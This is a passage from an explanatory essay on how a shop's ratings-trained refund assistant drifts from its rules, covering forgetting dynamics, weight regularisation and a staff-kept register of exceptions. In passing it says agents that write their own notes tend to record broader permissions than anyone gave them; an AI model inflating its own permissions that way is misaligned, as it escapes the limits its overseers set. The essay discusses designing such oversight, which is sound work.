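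The two losses have different causes. The models stopped using the dropped rules because every batch pushed the models in the same direction, and this took a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The representations faded because random differences between batches slowly moved the weights, which took a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time before a behaviour disappears but quadruples the time before the representations behind it fade.

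The same happened in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French began to fade only after that. If French returned to the training data before they faded, the model recovered it immediately. Once they had faded, relearning French was much harder.

By analogy, an assistant that has begun to pay every late customer may still distinguish good reasons from bad ones internally, so training it on a few correct refusals could restore the rule. After many more updates, a few refusals might not be enough. The assistant's answers would look the same in both cases, but the shop could train a copy on a small set of correct refusals and see how quickly it recovers.

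Luo and colleagues also found that pulling the weights towards their original values could preserve the representations, although the models stopped using the dropped rules just as quickly. Such a pull would therefore keep drift reversible without preventing it. It could also hinder learning that requires a large change in the weights, and Cheng and Lippl found that a strong pull could make a model answer incorrectly in cases near an exception. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero instead, could make the representations fade sooner.

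These experiments trained models to imitate a narrower range of text and didn't use rewards. The researchers saw a similar delay in existing code-writing models, but only in some cases. The findings are a reason to act on drift early, but a shop can't use them to predict how many weeks it has to do so.

### A register of exceptions

All these methods let the assistant train on granted exceptions and are meant to contain the effects. The shop could instead keep the exceptions out of training and record them in a register, with a reason, scope and expiry date for each.

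| Exception | Reason | Scope | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late refund for one customer | In hospital from day 4 to day 31 | This order only | When the shop has paid |
| Extra time after a postal strike | Nobody in the region could send parcels | Orders delivered there in March, up to day 45 | 31 May |

Staff would write the entries, because agents that write their own notes tend to record broader permissions than anyone gave them. The payment system would release a late refund only if the order matched an entry. Matching by order number would keep the hospital entry from covering another customer who had bought the same shoes. If the assistant's policy drifted, it could still promise that customer a refund but could not pay it.

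The shop would have to exclude every rating on a late request from training, whatever the outcome, not just the ratings for justified exceptions. In the earlier example, 117 of the 1,000 late customers left ratings, 16 of them for justified hospital refunds. If the shop removed only those 16, the remaining 101 would all still favour paying. Leniency learned from ratings on other subjects, such as delivery charges, could also spread to refunds, so the shop would still need its probe set.

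The register would block more desirable learning than any of the other methods. The assistant would never get better at recognising a good reason, and patients would have to wait for a member of staff. The assistant also couldn't learn from customers how to refuse a late request kindly, unless staff wrote examples for it.

None of the experiments described so far tested a register like this with a model that learns from ratings. They support only parts of the idea. *Learning on the Job*, for example, found gains from precise written rules. It is reasonable to infer that a register would slow drift, but these experiments haven't shown it.

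A register can also turn into a second, unpublished policy if entries pile up. Expiry dates help because someone has to decide whether to renew each standing exception. The Tolerance Principle gives no usable quota, so the shop could review its rule whenever several exceptions have been granted for the same reason. If most of the entries in a quarter concern hospital stays, the shop could announce that days in hospital don't count towards the 30. In Schauer's view, the shop would already have been changing the rule by granting these exceptions, and the announcement would make the change public. Unrelated acts of compassion, which are true exceptions in Finkelstein's sense, could stay in the register.

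After the revision, a hospital refund on day 33 follows the rule. The shop can then deliberately train the assistant on such refunds, paired with refused near-miss cases, and update its probe set to match. Once the new rule is published, every late customer can see which reason to give, so more of them may claim to have been in hospital. But patients who believed the old deadline and never asked for a refund can also see that they qualify.
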